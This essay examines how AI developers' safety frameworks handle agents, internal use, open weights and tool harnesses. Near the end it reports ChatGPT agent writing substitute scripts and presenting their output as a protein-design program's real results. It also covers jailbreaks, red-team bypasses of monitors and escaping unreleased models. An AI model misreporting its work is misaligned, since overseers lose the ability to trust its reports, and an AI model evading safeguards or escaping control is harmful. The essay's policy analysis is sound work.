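# How agents, internal use, open weights and other new ways of deploying AI changed developers' safety frameworks

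## How the first safety frameworks worked and what product they assumed

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer names the dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and the safeguards it must have in place for each one before it goes further. The frameworks address large dangers, such as help with biological weapons, automated cyberattacks, and AI systems that copy themselves beyond anyone's control. They apply to "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. Companies adopted the first frameworks voluntarily.

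The idea for these frameworks came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) lists what a good policy should cover: limits (which observations would show that it is unsafe to keep scaling a model up), protections, evaluation, and a response if the model's capabilities exceed what the protections can handle. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

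The typical frontier product at that time was a chat assistant, or a programming interface (API) through which other companies' software sent text to the same model. Either way, the model ran on servers the developer controlled. Developers have since used models in ways that fit this description less well: as agents that carry out long tasks through software, as tools for their own staff before any release, and as files that anyone can download. How badly those uses strained the frameworks depends on what the first versions assumed.

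### One rule from start to finish

The clearest rule is the one on misuse in version 1.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which Anthropic (2023) put into effect on 19 September. Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2, meaning that the model showed early signs of dangerous knowledge but did not add much to the existing risk.

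A model reaches ASL-3 if access to it would substantially raise the risk that someone deliberately causes a catastrophe, compared with access to search engines and textbooks alone. Anthropic had in mind catastrophes that cause thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A latent ability also counts if someone could bring it out with further work costing less than 1% of the original training, because a person who stole the model could train it to stop refusing harmful requests.

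Anthropic committed to testing its models for warning signs after every fourfold increase in "effective compute" (a measure of training effort that also credits better methods), and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It aimed to design the tests so that warning signs would appear at about one-sixth of the effective compute at the level it was worried about. A model that narrowly avoided showing them at one check would then still be below that level at the next, after at most a fourfold increase. Testers also had to make sure that a model's refusals of dangerous requests did not hide what it could do.

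If the alarm went off, the rule required two kinds of safeguards. Before training any further, Anthropic had to have security that made anyone other than state-backed attackers unlikely to succeed in stealing the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model. Before deployment, world-class experts had to attack the model with all its protections switched on, a practice called red-teaming. They had to spend at least dozens of hours on each topic and fail to get help that would significantly enable a catastrophe.

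If the required security is ready, training continues. Otherwise, Anthropic pauses training while it works out how serious the test result is. If the test was oversensitive, Anthropic develops new ones, but if the danger is real, training stays paused until the security is ready. If the model has already passed the threshold, Anthropic locks down the weights, and its chief executive and head of security meet to decide whether to delete them. Anthropic releases the model only after the red team's attacks on it have failed.

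### Three versions and a summit

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), staff grade a model from low to critical, both without and with safeguards, on four risks: cybersecurity, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), persuasion, and autonomy. OpenAI may release a model only if its grade with safeguards is medium or below, and may develop it further only if that grade is high or below.

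In one of OpenAI's own examples, a newly trained model scores "high" on persuasion. An internal Safety Advisory Group accepts the evidence and agrees on a set of safeguards, and the company's leadership approves the plan, which the board has the power to overrule. Staff then test the model again with the safeguards on, and it scores "medium". An outside auditor confirms the result, if OpenAI can find a qualified one, and OpenAI releases the model. The model still has the dangerous ability, so the decision to release it is only as good as the safeguards are in the place where people use it.

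Google DeepMind published version 1.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 May 2024. The framework sets thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, in autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. The company aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The framework also sets out increasing levels of deployment safeguards. The lowest level is ordinary safety training and filters. At higher levels, before deployment, the developer must make a safety case (a structured argument that a given use is acceptably safe) and have a red team confirm that the safeguards meet a set target. The highest level is complete prevention of access, which Google DeepMind described as an open research problem.

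Google DeepMind's framework was the loosest of the three. The company had not yet decided which level of safeguards each capability required, and it planned to have the framework working only by early 2025. If a model triggered the warnings before safeguards were ready, the company would put the model on hold "or implement additional protocols", which could mean more precise tests.

Four days later the practice gained government backing. In the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sixteen organisations, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Samsung and Zhipu.ai, voluntarily promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. They also promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds.

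It did spread the habit, though unevenly. The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) counts twelve published policies. All twelve contain safeguards for deployment, but only nine have capability thresholds, nine have conditions for halting deployment, and eight have conditions for halting development. Some companies therefore listed protections without a rule for deciding when those protections are insufficient.

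### What the safeguards take for granted

Most lists of safeguards begin with refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to turn down requests for help in causing harm. This training adjusts the model's weights, and someone else can undo it by adjusting them again. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that such training "can almost certainly be fine-tuned away" for under 1% of what the model cost to train. (Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data.) Refusal also depends on the request looking harmful, so a model is unlikely to refuse if it sees only one innocent step of a longer plan.

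Filters are a second line of defense. Anthropic already ran a separate classifier, a model that sorts text into harmful and harmless, on users' messages and Claude's answers. It covered Anthropic's chat site, its API, and the distribution partners that resold Claude. This works only if every exchange passes through a machine running the classifier. Anthropic could ensure that on its own servers but depended on contracts with its partners, so the RSP commits it to writing equivalent safety measures into those contracts.

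Logs are useful only if somebody keeps them and the right people can read them. For ASL-3 models, Anthropic required inputs and outputs to be stored for at least 30 days to help in an emergency, but noted that the customer might store them, for instance in its own cloud account. Records in a customer's account may help investigators afterwards, if the customer cooperates, but they are much less useful to a developer trying to notice misuse as it happens.

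Anthropic's usage policy allowed the company to restrict access in cases of extreme misuse. OpenAI's *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025) says that its platform safety teams write the usage policies, monitor how people use the models in production, act against violations and pass on what they learn to the safety researchers. These measures assume that the dangerous party is a customer with an account, and that cutting the customer off ends the danger.

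The commitment to patch jailbreaks assumes the most about the product. Users regularly find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards, and Anthropic promised to promptly fix any that could enable catastrophe. As an example of a prompt fix, it gave one made within half the time in which the harm could realistically occur. A developer can promise this only if it runs the model itself, so that one change on its servers reaches everyone. The same is true of Anthropic's plan for a released model that turns out to be more dangerous than its tests had shown, which was to stop supplying it to new customers and add protections for existing ones.

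The red-teaming standard also assumes that a person reads the model's answer and then uses it to cause harm. The experts must fail to extract *information* of a quality and detail that would significantly enable catastrophic misuse. This assumption was fair for a chat assistant in 2023, and it is where the text most plainly reflects a chat product.

### What the authors already saw coming

Anthropic's first RSP, written in September 2023, considered agents as well as chat. Under it, a model can also reach ASL-3 by showing early signs of autonomous replication, the ability to gather resources and keep copies of itself running without human help. (Later versions no longer have this threshold in the same form.) Anthropic listed five sample tasks, each giving the model a command line with an internet connection. One task is to set up a fake copy of Anthropic's API that steals access keys, and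 another is to write a worm that spreads across badly secured machines. A model passes a task if it succeeds once in ten tries, on a budget of roughly $1,000 per try, and it reaches the threshold if it passes half the tasks.

The same document applies its ASL-3 measures to a model's outputs inside the company as well as outside it, whereas OpenAI defined deployment as release "for external impact". Anthropic committed to log all internal use of ASL-3 models, including training runs, for at least 30 days, and to monitor the logs for harmful use and unexpected attempts by a model to act in the real world. If it offered fine-tuning or released weights, the red team would have to test those too, which Anthropic conceded might make the test impossible to pass. It also allowed for vetted users, such as cancer researchers who need biological capabilities that the public should not have.

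Nearly all of this foresight is in the ASL-3 part of the policy, which applied to no model then in existence. Anthropic noted that the policy did not change any current use of Claude. The ASL-2 measures, which were in force, consisted of published model documentation, a usage policy, a channel for reporting problems, refusal training and classifiers. Apart from a clause on filtering customers' fine-tuning data, these were measures for a hosted chat model.

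OpenAI's text has a similar tilt. Its autonomy scale runs from a model that takes single actions on instruction up to one that can survive and replicate "in the wild", and its two upper grades for cybersecurity explicitly concern a model equipped with tools. But on OpenAI's illustrative scorecard, an imaginary model scores "medium" on autonomy because it can chain actions together, rent server space and complete freelance jobs. With safeguards on, it drops to "low" because it now takes only single actions when told to and fails at the rest. The safeguards in this example reduce autonomy by stopping the model from working as an agent. OpenAI's rules did not require this, since a "medium" model could be released, and such a safeguard was unlikely to survive a decision to sell agents.

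In its framework, Google DeepMind defined a model's capabilities to include anything it could do after foreseeable fine-tuning and "scaffolding", the software that turns a model into a working system. It noted that releasing a model's weights may let others remove the safeguards, and it included automated monitoring of large internal deployments in one of its higher levels of safeguards. But it treated autonomy as something people might misuse, and left misalignment (a model pursuing ends its developer did not intend) to future versions. When Google DeepMind (2024) announced the framework, it said it would keep adjusting the safeguards as it came to understand the contexts in which it deployed its models.

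"Designed for chat" is therefore too crude a description of the first frameworks, which looked well ahead at what models might become able to do. They offered much less on how a developer would restrain such a model outside a chat with a customer on the developer's own servers. The table lists each assumption beside the uses that break it. Some uses break an assumption only partly. A cloud partner, for example, can run the developer's classifier under contract, whereas someone who has downloaded the weights can leave it out.

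| Safeguard | What it presupposes | Deployment that breaks the presupposition |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Only the developer can change the weights; the harmful purpose is visible in the request | Open weights; fine-tuning services; agents that split a task into harmless-looking steps |
| Input and output filters | Every exchange passes through a machine where the developer's classifier runs | Open weights; cloud resale, unless the partner runs the filter |
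| Usage logs | The developer holds the records and may read them | Cloud resale; government customers with confidential work |
| Account bans | The source of danger is an outside customer, and a ban ends the access | Open weights; use inside the company; training runs in which the model itself misbehaves |
| Patching and withdrawal | The developer runs every copy | Open weights |
| Red-teaming for dangerous information | A person reads the output and decides what to do with it | Models with tools; agents |
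| Checks before release | The danger begins when outsiders get access | Use inside the company; training and testing runs with tools |
| One set of restrictions for all users | No legitimate user needs the dangerous capability | Vetted access; government customers |

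## What counts as a deployment

Safety frameworks usually require a company to test a model, or have safeguards ready, before it "deploys" the model, so the company's definition of that word determines when these requirements take effect. If deployment means a public launch, engineers can use a new model for months before the rules on deployment apply.

Four main events could count as a deployment: a public launch, any access by outsiders, use by the company's own staff, and the development of the model itself. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have made different choices, and each has changed its wording over time.

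### The early definitions

OpenAI's 2023 beta defines deployment as "the spectrum of ways of releasing a technology for external impact". This covers a trial with a handful of customers as well as a public launch, but the word "external" leaves out use inside the company. OpenAI defined development separately, as the activities that enhance the technology, and some internal uses fit neither definition. Staff who use a finished but unreleased model to check contracts, for example, are neither releasing nor enhancing it. If the model instead writes code for its successor, that could be called development, for which the beta's limit was one grade looser than its limit for deployment.

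Anthropic's 2023 policy had covered internal use only at ASL-3. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) includes employees in its definition of Deployment Standards, the measures that keep use safe for users and customers "as well as internal users (i.e., our employees)". This definition applies at every safety level, including ASL-2, which covered all of Anthropic's models at the time. At ASL-3, however, a system open to the general public has to withstand intensive red-teaming, while Anthropic relies on access controls and monitoring for internal use, safety testing and sufficiently trusted users.

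Anthropic's testing schedule does not depend on deployment. Under version 2.0, a model needs a full assessment when it is "notably more capable" than the last model that had one. This still means either a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning, prompting and the software around the model. Anthropic tracks these improvements by elapsed time because it has no good way to measure them. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, can also order a full assessment at any other time.

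The result decides whether Anthropic may "deploy or store" the model under its existing safeguards. The word "store" matters here, because merely keeping the weights of a dangerous model brings in the security rules, even if nobody ever uses it. Of the early definitions, this one leaves the least outside. (Anthropic has revised the policy several times since.)

### OpenAI's testing scope clause

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) appeared in April 2025, sixteen months after the beta. Section 3.2, headed "Testing scope", contains a general rule and a list of examples. The rule is that the framework applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report already deals with the resulting risks. (A Safeguards Report sets out how a given deployment could lead to severe harm and what would prevent it.) OpenAI's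 examples are:

- every frontier model that it plans to deploy externally, such as its reasoning models o1 and o3;
- any agentic system that substantially advances the frontier of capability, "including significant agents deployed only internally";
- any significant change in how it deploys an existing model, "e.g. enabling finetuning, releasing weights, or significant new features", if the existing reports on capabilities or safeguards then no longer reasonably apply;
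- incremental updates, and distilled models (smaller models trained on the outputs of larger ones), if their capabilities rise unexpectedly and significantly.

The clause can also apply to models still in development. If OpenAI's forecasts and threat models suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before its external release, OpenAI picks a suitable checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through development) and applies the framework to it. The Safety Advisory Group decides doubtful cases.

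The clause names internal-only agents, fine-tuning and the release of weights, which is a real change from "external impact", but each comes with a condition. An internal agent has to be "significant" and has to push the frontier forward substantially, so the fifth agent that OpenAI builds on the same model probably doesn't count. It is less clear whether the clause covers a very capable internal model that isn't an agent. The list contains only examples, so the general rule might still cover such a model, but that depends on whether internal use is a "deployment" at all.

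OpenAI reopens its assessment when it offers fine-tuning or releases a model's weights only if the old reports no longer apply. They seem unlikely to apply to a release of weights, because OpenAI wants its tests to match the access that people will have, for example by fine-tuning the model before releasing its weights. Whether they apply to a fine-tuning service is more a matter of judgement, because OpenAI can still screen what customers do with it.

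A footnote narrows the clause further. If OpenAI has found that a model does not reach the "High" threshold, versions that it distills, fine-tunes or compresses from that model will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. This saves a lot of work, but it is in tension with the preceding section of the framework, where OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model might do in real use.

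A system that is in scope only has to be tested. The safeguards it then needs depend on the danger, and the events that trigger them differ from those that trigger testing. For a model with High biological capability, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse "before external deployment". If OpenAI tested an internal agent and found that it had this capability, the company would therefore have to provide only stronger security until outsiders got access.

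### Google DeepMind's glossary

Google DeepMind added a glossary to its framework in version 3.1, in April 2026, nearly two years after version 1.0. It now calls any release to entities outside Google an external deployment, or a "low-risk external deployment" if the release is small, private and restricted to particular groups. A release restricted to Google employees is an internal deployment, or a "high-risk internal deployment" if the use could enable severe threats. The two examples of such uses are building internal security infrastructure and automating machine-learning research.

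This is the clearest vocabulary in any of the three frameworks, but the main test is tied to only one of these categories. Google DeepMind commits to fully assessing a new model's dangerous capabilities before its first *external* deployment. In 2024 it had aimed to test at regular intervals, whether or not a launch was coming. It still intends to manage risk throughout development "as appropriate", and it compares later versions of a model with the last version it fully assessed, but the first external deployment is the only firm deadline for testing a new model.

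If a model has reached one of the thresholds for machine-learning research or misalignment, Google DeepMind must approve high-risk internal deployments in advance. But staff could already be using a new model for such work before anyone has assessed whether it has reached a threshold. Google DeepMind partly addresses this for the research thresholds, where it may also look at how much its own research is speeding up. However, the lower research threshold describes a model that "has been used to accelerate AI development", which nobody can observe until the use is well under way.

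### Training as the event

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains one trigger that doesn't depend on plans for deployment. OpenAI requires safeguards during development if a model has reached the "Critical" threshold or forecasts suggest that it will. In April 2025, OpenAI had no such model and expected to update the framework before it had one.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*, 2026). Two weeks later, on 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach the Critical level, which it did in cybersecurity.

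OpenAI proposed a broader trigger within the month. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that no frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) should continue without structured safety documentation, whether or not anyone has found a dangerous capability. This was what OpenAI believed developers should do, and it was still working on a framework to make the practice a rule. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* permits early assessment but does not require it, stating only that risk assessment "may take place" throughout a model's lifecycle, including during development.

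The most complete scheme is in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026 after several incidents with unreleased models. OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and a model has to pass a safety review to move from one stage to the next. During research, OpenAI confines models to isolated computing environments called sandboxes. For internal deployment, it tests their alignment and closely monitors their behavior. For external deployment, it adds protection against misuse by the public.

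The line between research and internal deployment depends on what the model can access as well as who is using it. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, OpenAI trains frontier models in environments that are not connected to the live internet. Once a model is deployed internally, staff can connect it to the internet, the messaging service Slack, code repositories and the company's own infrastructure. In just under three years, internal use at OpenAI went from fitting neither of two definitions to being a stage with its own entrance review.

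### Five hard cases

Every definition based on outside access covers a preview for fifty vetted firms, though the consequences vary. Under version 2 of its framework, OpenAI would have to test the model, and could then count the vetting as a safeguard on the grounds that trusted users are unlikely to misuse it. At ASL-3, Anthropic could give trusted firms a version with fewer restrictions if other controls provided equivalent assurance. When a release was limited, Anthropic also expected to share the details of its tests with the US government instead of publishing them.

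Google DeepMind could treat the preview as a low-risk external deployment. It may then skip the full assessment if the responsible internal body accepts the risk that would remain even if the model had reached a threshold. Its example is a release to "a small number of trusted testers", but it doesn't specify how many. Fifty large firms, each with thousands of employees, would not easily fit that description.

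**A checkpoint lent to an outside tester.** This now happens. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. Assessors can see model checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on their task, and Apollo will have access to some unreleased models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

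In external safety testing, outsiders have access to a model that stays inside the company. Google DeepMind's glossary does not clearly cover this arrangement, since a visiting assessor is not an employee and it is debatable whether the company has "released" anything. A strict rule would also require the company to finish assessing the model before it could admit the people who are supposed to help assess it. Some exemption therefore makes sense, and Anthropic's approach of grouping safety testing with internal use, under access controls and monitoring, seems about right.

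Anthropic's definition of deployment clearly covers an unreleased model that writes the company's code, because employees are users. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework probably covers it too, since a model that writes and runs code is an agent, but only if the model also substantially advances the frontier. At Google DeepMind, the answer depends on what the code is for. Automating AI research is high-risk internal use, whereas improving a spreadsheet feature is ordinary internal use, for which the framework requires no deployment safeguards.

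**When an old model gets a new tool**, the model has not changed, so a rule tied to the launch of new models does not apply. OpenAI's 2025 clause handles this best, because a "significant new feature" can reopen the assessment immediately. Anthropic relied on a safety margin. It tested models with tools and supporting software from the beginning, allowed for some improvement after the test, and tested again after six months.

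Google DeepMind also tries to test models with the additions people are likely to make. It reassesses later versions of a model if they have meaningful new capabilities, but it is unclear whether a model with the same weights and a new tool counts as a new version. Testing in advance should work well for tools the testers can foresee, such as a web browser in 2024, but less well for tools nobody had in mind when they designed the test.

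**A model in a training run with network access** is the hardest case for any definition based on use, because nobody is using the model yet. Google DeepMind explicitly exempts further development from its requirements for deployment safeguards, although its security measures still apply. Anthropic's 2.0 rules might require a test during the run if effective compute had grown enough. They would also require strong security for a sufficiently capable model, but mainly to stop people from stealing the weights. OpenAI's version 2 covers the run only if forecasts had singled the model out or if the model was at or near the Critical level. Under the November 2026 scheme, the run belongs to the research stage and OpenAI has to contain the model.

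The table gives the most natural reading of each text. A company can always do more than its wording requires.

| Case | OpenAI, beta (2023) | Anthropic, 2.0 (2024) | OpenAI, version 2 (2025) | Google DeepMind, 3.1 (2026) | OpenAI, three stages (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preview for fifty vetted firms | Yes | Yes, possibly with different controls | Yes | Yes, but the company may skip the full assessment | Yes |
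| Checkpoint lent to an outside tester | Unclear | Yes, with access controls and monitoring | Only if OpenAI selects that checkpoint | Probably, but the company may skip the full assessment | Unclear; the model may still be in research |
| Unreleased model that writes the company's code | Only as development | Yes | Yes, if it is a significant agent that advances the frontier | Only for high-risk uses, once the model has reached a threshold | Yes |
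| Old model with a new tool | Unclear | At the next six-month check, or earlier if the officer orders it | Yes, if the old reports no longer fit | Only if it counts as a new version with new capabilities | No new stage, so no new review |
| Training run with network access | Only as development | Security rules, and a test if compute has grown enough | Only if forecasts point to severe risk, or at the Critical level | Security rules only | Yes, as research |

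### Narrow and broad triggers

A narrow trigger has advantages because everyone knows when a public launch happens, and outsiders can check whether the company published its test results by then. But it doesn't cover anything that happens before launch. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* describes two incidents that OpenAI reported in a single week of July 2026, both involving models the public had never been able to use. One ended in a break-in at another company. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared it to a new airplane that crashes on a test flight and lands on people who weren't passengers.

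A company can respond by widening the trigger, but it then has to apply it constantly. Anthropic had this problem with its original three-month schedule, which it found "forced teams to prioritize" frequent tests over more thorough ones and over improving the methods. Anthropic wanted a full round of testing to take about a month, which leaves two months to build better tests on a three-month cycle and five on a six-month cycle. But on the longer cycle, a gradual improvement, such as better prompting, can go unexamined for twice as long.

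By 2025 OpenAI could release better models more often, because advances in reasoning produced new capabilities with less additional training. It decided to run automated tests on every covered model and to save "deep dives", such as work with outside experts or laboratory studies, for cases that seemed to need them. Anthropic and Google DeepMind similarly use a quick check to decide whether a model needs the full assessment.

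This seems like the only practical way to run a broad trigger. It relies heavily on the quick check, though, because a model that wrongly passes may never get the thorough one. Even a well-timed test can measure the wrong thing. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that showed new kinds of failure during limited internal use. The company's existing pre-deployment tests had not caught these failures, and a wider definition of deployment would not have solved that problem. OpenAI paused access to the model.

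Companies also use qualifiers to keep broad triggers manageable. OpenAI's 2025 clause depends on words like "significant" and "substantial", and Google DeepMind follows its process "as appropriate". Some flexibility is unavoidable, since no company can redo its entire assessment for every minor change. But an outsider would struggle to check whether an internal agent was "significant", and the people who decide work for a company that wants to use the agent.

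Reviews between stages could ease the trade-off, because each review can cover less. Before internal deployment, the company can focus on whether the model behaves well enough to work with its staff and systems, and leave misuse by the public until it is considering a release. The reviews still take time, and according to IT之家, OpenAI acknowledges that requiring stronger evidence throughout training slows releases. The stages also don't cover changes made after the last review. If OpenAI gives a released model access to a customer's bank account, the model stays in external deployment, so the three stages would still need something like the 2025 clause on changed conditions.

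## Tool use and the difference between a model and a system

Giving an old model access to a bank account changes the system, which is the model together with its tools, memory, prompts and surrounding software. Engineers call this software a scaffold or a harness. The model's weights stay the same, and a test of the model alone would give the same score as before.

A language model by itself only takes in text and produces text. To give it a tool, a programmer writes software that looks in the model's output for requests, such as a web search or code to run, written in an agreed format. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the model's input, and runs the model again. This loop can repeat hundreds of times.

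The loop can take a model past a capability threshold in several ways. A search engine supplies facts that the training data lacked, and running code lets the model see when its first attempt failed. A model that can do each of a task's ten steps but loses track after the fourth may need only better notes to finish.

Adding tools or improving the loop that calls the model requires no new training, so either can happen after release. The developer may add a browser a year later, or a customer may write a better loop over a weekend. A test of the model alone is then a poor guide to what an attacker could do with the full system.

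### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to discover the rules, work out the goal and reach it in few moves. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, two days after OpenAI announced that the model had reached the company's Critical level in cybersecurity. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

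With the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI features, designed for the company's own models, that preserve hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. This improves Astra's memory without giving it a browser or any other new source of information.

The two headline scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons, so it is better to compare them row by row:

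| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At the same reasoning setting, Astra scores 36 to 81 percentage points higher in the adapter than in the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scores 34 points higher with no reasoning in the adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. The adapter runs also cost less at every setting.

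The model still matters a great deal. On the Standard harness, OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, a very large improvement. Many news reports, including TNW's, compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9% instead, which is unfair because Astra got that score with a different harness.

For dangerous capabilities, these results matter mainly for how models are tested. Anyone who had tested Astra only with the Standard harness would have badly underestimated what the same weights could do on these games. But the scores don't show that Astra is dangerous. As ARC Prize acknowledges, the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the real world. There is also no reason to expect the same gain in biology or hacking. Better memory probably helps most with long tasks, such as breaking into a network step by step, and much less with answering a single question about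 a virus.

### How the frameworks handle tools

Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework partly treats the system as the thing to test. OpenAI requires safeguards for "covered systems", and defines its Critical level in cybersecurity partly by whether "a tool-augmented model" can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. In biology, the Critical level includes a model that someone could connect to equipment to make a biological threat from start to finish. But the High thresholds refer only to "the model", and OpenAI also writes of "covered models" and "covered deployments" without clearly distinguishing the terms.

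OpenAI's testing rules matter more than its vocabulary. Its tests are meant to approximate everything the attackers it has in mind could get out of the model. Testers therefore use the most capable settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and "the best presently-available scaffolds". For biological weapons, they look at what the system knows and whether it can use relevant tools, for instance to order materials online. OpenAI also promises to watch for better techniques and reassess as needed. Under its scope clause, adding a significant feature can also reopen an assessment.

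Version 2.0 of Anthropic's RSP calls for retesting after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements. The second trigger is the relevant one for tools, because a new harness doesn't add to the compute used in training.

In each full assessment, Anthropic also had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". It used "widely accessible" to mean techniques that a moderately resourced group could use without confidential information or large amounts of custom infrastructure.

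Anthropic's original policy set a sixfold safety buffer in effective compute. Version 2.0 replaced this with informal estimates of how further research would affect a model's capabilities. Anthropic explained that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict precisely how large a buffer it needed.

Under version 3.4 of the RSP, in effect since July 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months instead of relying on a six-month trigger. The report covers all its publicly deployed models and the evidence about what they can do. Between reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis if it releases a significantly more capable model, but adding a new tool to an old model might not count as such a release. A report's cutoff date can be up to 30 days before publication, so a tool launched just after the cutoff might not be covered for about seven months.

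Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework has a similar gap, since a new tool may not count as a new version of the model.

### The ChatGPT agent assessment

OpenAI faced the problem when it launched ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025. The product combined multi-step web research, a remote browser that the model could operate, a command line with limited network access, and connections to services such as Google Drive. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), its published account of its tests, describes the underlying model as a new one in the same family as o3. Comparisons with o3 therefore mix the effects of the tools and the new model.

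Several of the biology tests showed little change. On 350 questions about problems in virology experiments, the agent did no better than earlier models. On 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, it got the best score of any model tested but fell short of 42%, the median for 19 scientists with PhDs.

The agent did better when a task required reading many sources. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, chose ten very hard questions that needed a thorough literature search and that o3 usually got wrong. The agent answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. On 15 hard virology questions from another test, it failed as o3 had. Ten questions are a small sample, but SecureBio's virologists also found the agent better at locating obscure publications and at handling multi-part requests in one conversation. SecureBio thought that some of these abilities were qualitatively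 new and would be particularly useful to a malicious actor.

The product apparently changed during SecureBio's testing. The agent had been running long chains of searches and code, but it began to answer after a single step of reasoning that usually lasted about 15 seconds. Its scores on the questions SecureBio was testing at the time fell below o3's. The change unintentionally showed how much a result can depend on the way the system runs.

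Browsing can also inflate a model's test score, because the model may find the answers online without having the ability being tested. OpenAI had previously reported that o3 with browsing scored 43% on the protocol questions, and the figure fell after the company did more to remove this effect.

In cybersecurity, OpenAI focused on runs in which the agent couldn't browse but still had a standard set of hacking tools. OpenAI found little difference between the agent and o3, and concluded that the agent was below the High threshold. Turning off the browser prevented the agent from looking up solutions, but much of the evidence therefore came from a system without one of the product's main tools.

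In biology, a model reaches the High threshold if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this, but treated the launch as High anyway. It reasoned that its earlier models had already come close, and that a series of seemingly minor steps can add up to crossing the threshold. An OpenAI staff member quoted by Fortune (2025) said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without comprehensive protections. NTI's *Risky Business* praised the decision to act before the evidence was conclusive.

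The case is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem for the claim that tools push models across thresholds. *ChatGPT Agent*, a commentary on the system card, describes the agent's performance as similar to that of past models like o3. OpenAI then gave gpt-5-thinking the same precautionary classification, which suggests that general progress in its models mattered at least as much as the browser.

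### Safeguards around the agent

Because of the High classification, OpenAI added safeguards that covered the agent's tools as well as its answers. It trained the model to refuse all requests for help with biological weapons and to withhold detailed, actionable help with research that could be used for good or harm. It also added two automated monitors. The first, a fast classifier, flags anything related to biology, and the second, a reasoning model, decides whether the content is safe to show.

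The monitors scan users' messages, calls to external tools and the final output. Checking tool calls is useful because a dangerous step may never appear in the final output. On deliberately difficult examples, the second monitor caught 84% of the dangerous content, but about a third of its alarms were false. OpenAI accepted the false alarms to miss fewer dangerous exchanges. It also banned users who sought help with biological threats, and said it might report extreme cases to the police.

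FAR.AI, an outside research group, spent 40 hours attacking the system and found three ways past some of the defenses, but none past all of them. OpenAI also had people without a biology background answer questions about producing anthrax or abrin, a plant poison. The average score on abrin was 50.5% with the agent and 44.7% without it, while the average on anthrax was 36.9% with the agent and 37.8% without it. The study was designed to detect only a large effect, so a small one remains possible. The agent's protections were also on during the study, so the results provide little evidence of what the model could do without them.

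OpenAI also restricted some of the tools. To stop outsiders from hijacking the agent through text on a web page, it turned off ChatGPT's memory at launch and limited the command line mostly to downloading images and certain datasets. It said it might revisit both restrictions. Lifting them would give users a more capable system than the one it launched.

### Tools that nobody tested

A developer cannot test a model with every tool that customers will attach to it. Many of these tools don't exist when the model comes out, and a company that uses the model through an API can connect it to private software the developer has never seen. The developer's tests therefore cover only a few of the systems that people will eventually build.

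One response is to test with strong general-purpose tools, since a capable model can use them to make more specialised ones. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find its way, handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. Letting a model run code can thus substitute for many tools that the testers never thought of.

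When SecureBio asked ChatGPT agent to use a program for designing proteins, the agent couldn't install or run it. Instead, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the program's real results. The test therefore didn't cover what the agent could do for a customer who already had the program working.

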